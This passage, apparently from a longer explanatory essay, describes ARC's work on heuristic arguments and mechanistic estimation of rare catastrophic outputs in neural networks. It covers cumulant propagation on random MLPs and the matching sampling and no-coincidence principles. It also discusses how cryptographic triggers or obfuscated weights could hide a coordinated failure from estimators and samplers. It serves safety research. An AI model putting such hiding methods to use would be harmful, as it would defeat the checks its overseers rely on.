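Of these three treatments, only a worst-case bound on the remainder gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how the unexplained terms are related, but the bound quickly becomes too large to use.

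Another treatment replaces the unexplained terms with the values they take on other inputs, as causal scrubbing does to test a hypothesis. A guarantee based on this result would describe the altered network, not the original. If each of the hundred terms takes its value from a different random input, the terms become independent by construction. The altered network's total would have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, even if the real terms always move together and add up to 1 or −1. Copying all hundred values from the same input preserves their correlations with one another but removes any dependence between them and the explained part of the network.

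The remaining possibility is to presume terms are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a general theory of such reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which later funded Gross and colleagues' project. They call such an argument a heuristic argument. It has definite steps, like a proof, but new information can overturn its conclusion.

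Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 429. But they aren't independent, because if n is odd, so is n + 2. Correcting for this doubles the estimate. Correcting for divisibility by 3 multiplies it by ¾, because n and n + 2 both avoid being multiples of 3 less often than independence would suggest. Further corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring the estimate to about one in 325, which agrees closely with actual counts. These corrections account for known structure in the primes, but they don't prove that the estimate is right.

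### Probabilities too small to sample

ARC's main use for such arguments is low-probability estimation, or estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. For example, the 20-unit version of the detector gives an unsafe output only if all 20 units are on, and each is on for half of all inputs. Presuming the units are independent gives a probability of 1/2²⁰, which is exactly right and requires no test runs.

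The estimate can also be far too low. If all 20 units copied the same input bit, they would turn on together half the time, and the presumption of independence would understate that probability by a factor of about 500,000. The estimate is also only a rate, so it doesn't identify u* or protect against someone who knows u*.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods for estimating how likely a small language model is to produce a rare output. Some search for inputs that make the output more likely, then weight the results to correct for the search, as Asiaee and Angell and colleagues do. Others fit a simple distribution to the network's internal activations and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the output. Both kinds beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods did best. But a search needs some way to find inputs that lead towards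 the rare output, and a cryptographic trigger could leave it without one. According to a summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

That work aims at what ARC calls mechanistic estimates, which are based on a network's structure instead of a sample of its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical network whose output averages zero according to a heuristic argument, but is 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tries. Anyone using sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate changes only by the contribution of those hundred inputs, which is 100/2ⁿ for a network with n input bits, until someone finds a structural reason for other inputs to behave the same way.

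### Beating sampling on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report ARC's most developed result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate a random-weight MLP's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it.

Cumulant propagation describes the activations in each layer with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a joint normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. It drops all cumulants above a chosen order K, which amounts to assuming that neurons have no more complicated relationships.

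The small network from the previous section shows what the higher orders contribute. It computes a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0). If x has a standard normal distribution, a and b each have a mean of about 0.40. If we tracked only means, we would estimate the mean of a × b as 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16. The true mean is 0, because at least one of a and b is always 0. The covariance of a and b is −0.16, and adding it corrects the estimate.

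In a wide random network, different neurons are only weakly correlated, so the dropped terms are small. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so the algorithm has to treat products of a neuron with itself separately. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed this and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. With both adjustments, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

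They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small target errors, their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy as sampling and is faster by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments use max(x, 0). For networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

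The advantage is greater for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated the probability that a value in the last layer exceeds 3, using about as many operations as it takes to draw 5,695 ordinary samples. For probabilities below one in 5,695, a sample of that size is worse than guessing zero. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million.

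If such estimates worked for trained networks, developers could train a model directly to make a dangerous event less likely, even if the event never occurred during training. As a first test, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

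ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction in a post on the result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Training can make particular higher-order relationships important, so the algorithm would need extra information, which ARC calls advice, about which ones to track. The inductive step would be a way to update this advice after each training step. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained. It expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs even when both are random, because reusing the same weights allows more structure to arise by chance.

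### What the estimate guarantees

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network whose input has two parts, a context c and a remaining part x, and the task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle says that every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's own description, from which a mechanistic estimator can achieve

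average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · (average over c of the output's variance)

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the error of ordinary sampling with 1/ε² samples. Without the context c, an explanation could satisfy the condition by simply stating the answer. The principle is not fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

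A bound of this kind limits an average squared error. The theorem about random MLPs also does this, averaging over random weights. If the mean squared error is one in a million, Markov's inequality implies that the estimate is off by more than 0.01 for at most 1% of random networks. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network, and a trained network is not a random draw.

The condition is also too weak to guarantee good estimates of rare events. The detector's output has a variance of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so an estimator matches a sample of 1,000 inputs if its squared error is at most 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Always returning zero would give a squared error of 9.1 × 10⁻¹³, a thousand times smaller. ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator which matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. The hope for good estimates of catastrophic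 failures depends on this expectation, not on the principle itself.

A false explanation can only weaken a compact proof, because the verifier checks the explanation against the weights. For mechanistic estimates, ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation it receives, and argues this is acceptable if the process that produces explanations is accurate on average over the randomness of training. A safety claim based on such an estimate would therefore also need evidence about that process.

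The estimator needs a mathematical description of the inputs as well, and nobody has one for the prompts people type. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post giving one ARC researcher's account of the programme, proposes learning the input distribution from samples. The reasoning is that training may have selected weights that make the network look good to its developers, while nothing has selected the data to mislead them. This argument doesn't cover users who choose their inputs to cause harm.

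### Structure hidden in the weights

The presumption of independence is most dangerous when the remainder contains structure that nobody has found. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe detector that sounds an alarm only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold on one input in 10¹⁸, and we could estimate that rate from about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸. But if they always hold together, the true rate is one in a million, and the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a trillion.

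ARC's answer starts from its no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a network's behavior would be extremely unlikely under a heuristic argument, the behavior must have a structural reason that an explanation could point out. If three conditions always coincide, for example, a shared component might control all of them. On this view, a failed estimate is a sign that the explanation is missing something.

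The objection is that a reason can exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe that a way of scrambling code called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody who sees a scrambled version of one could tell, in a practical amount of time, which program it came from. A neural network is also a program, so if someone scrambled its weights this way, the structure behind a coordinated failure could be impossible to find in practice. Sampling would not help either if the failure happened on only one in a trillion inputs.

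The *Mike's-Eye View* post accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in such a case. It proposes monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights, before later steps can obscure it. The explanation would then be built up as the network trains, and ARC hopes that producing it would take no longer than the training.

This proposal is still mostly a plan. The post says that ARC has no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Monitoring also requires access to the whole training process, so it would not help someone who receives only the finished weights from a developer they don't trust.
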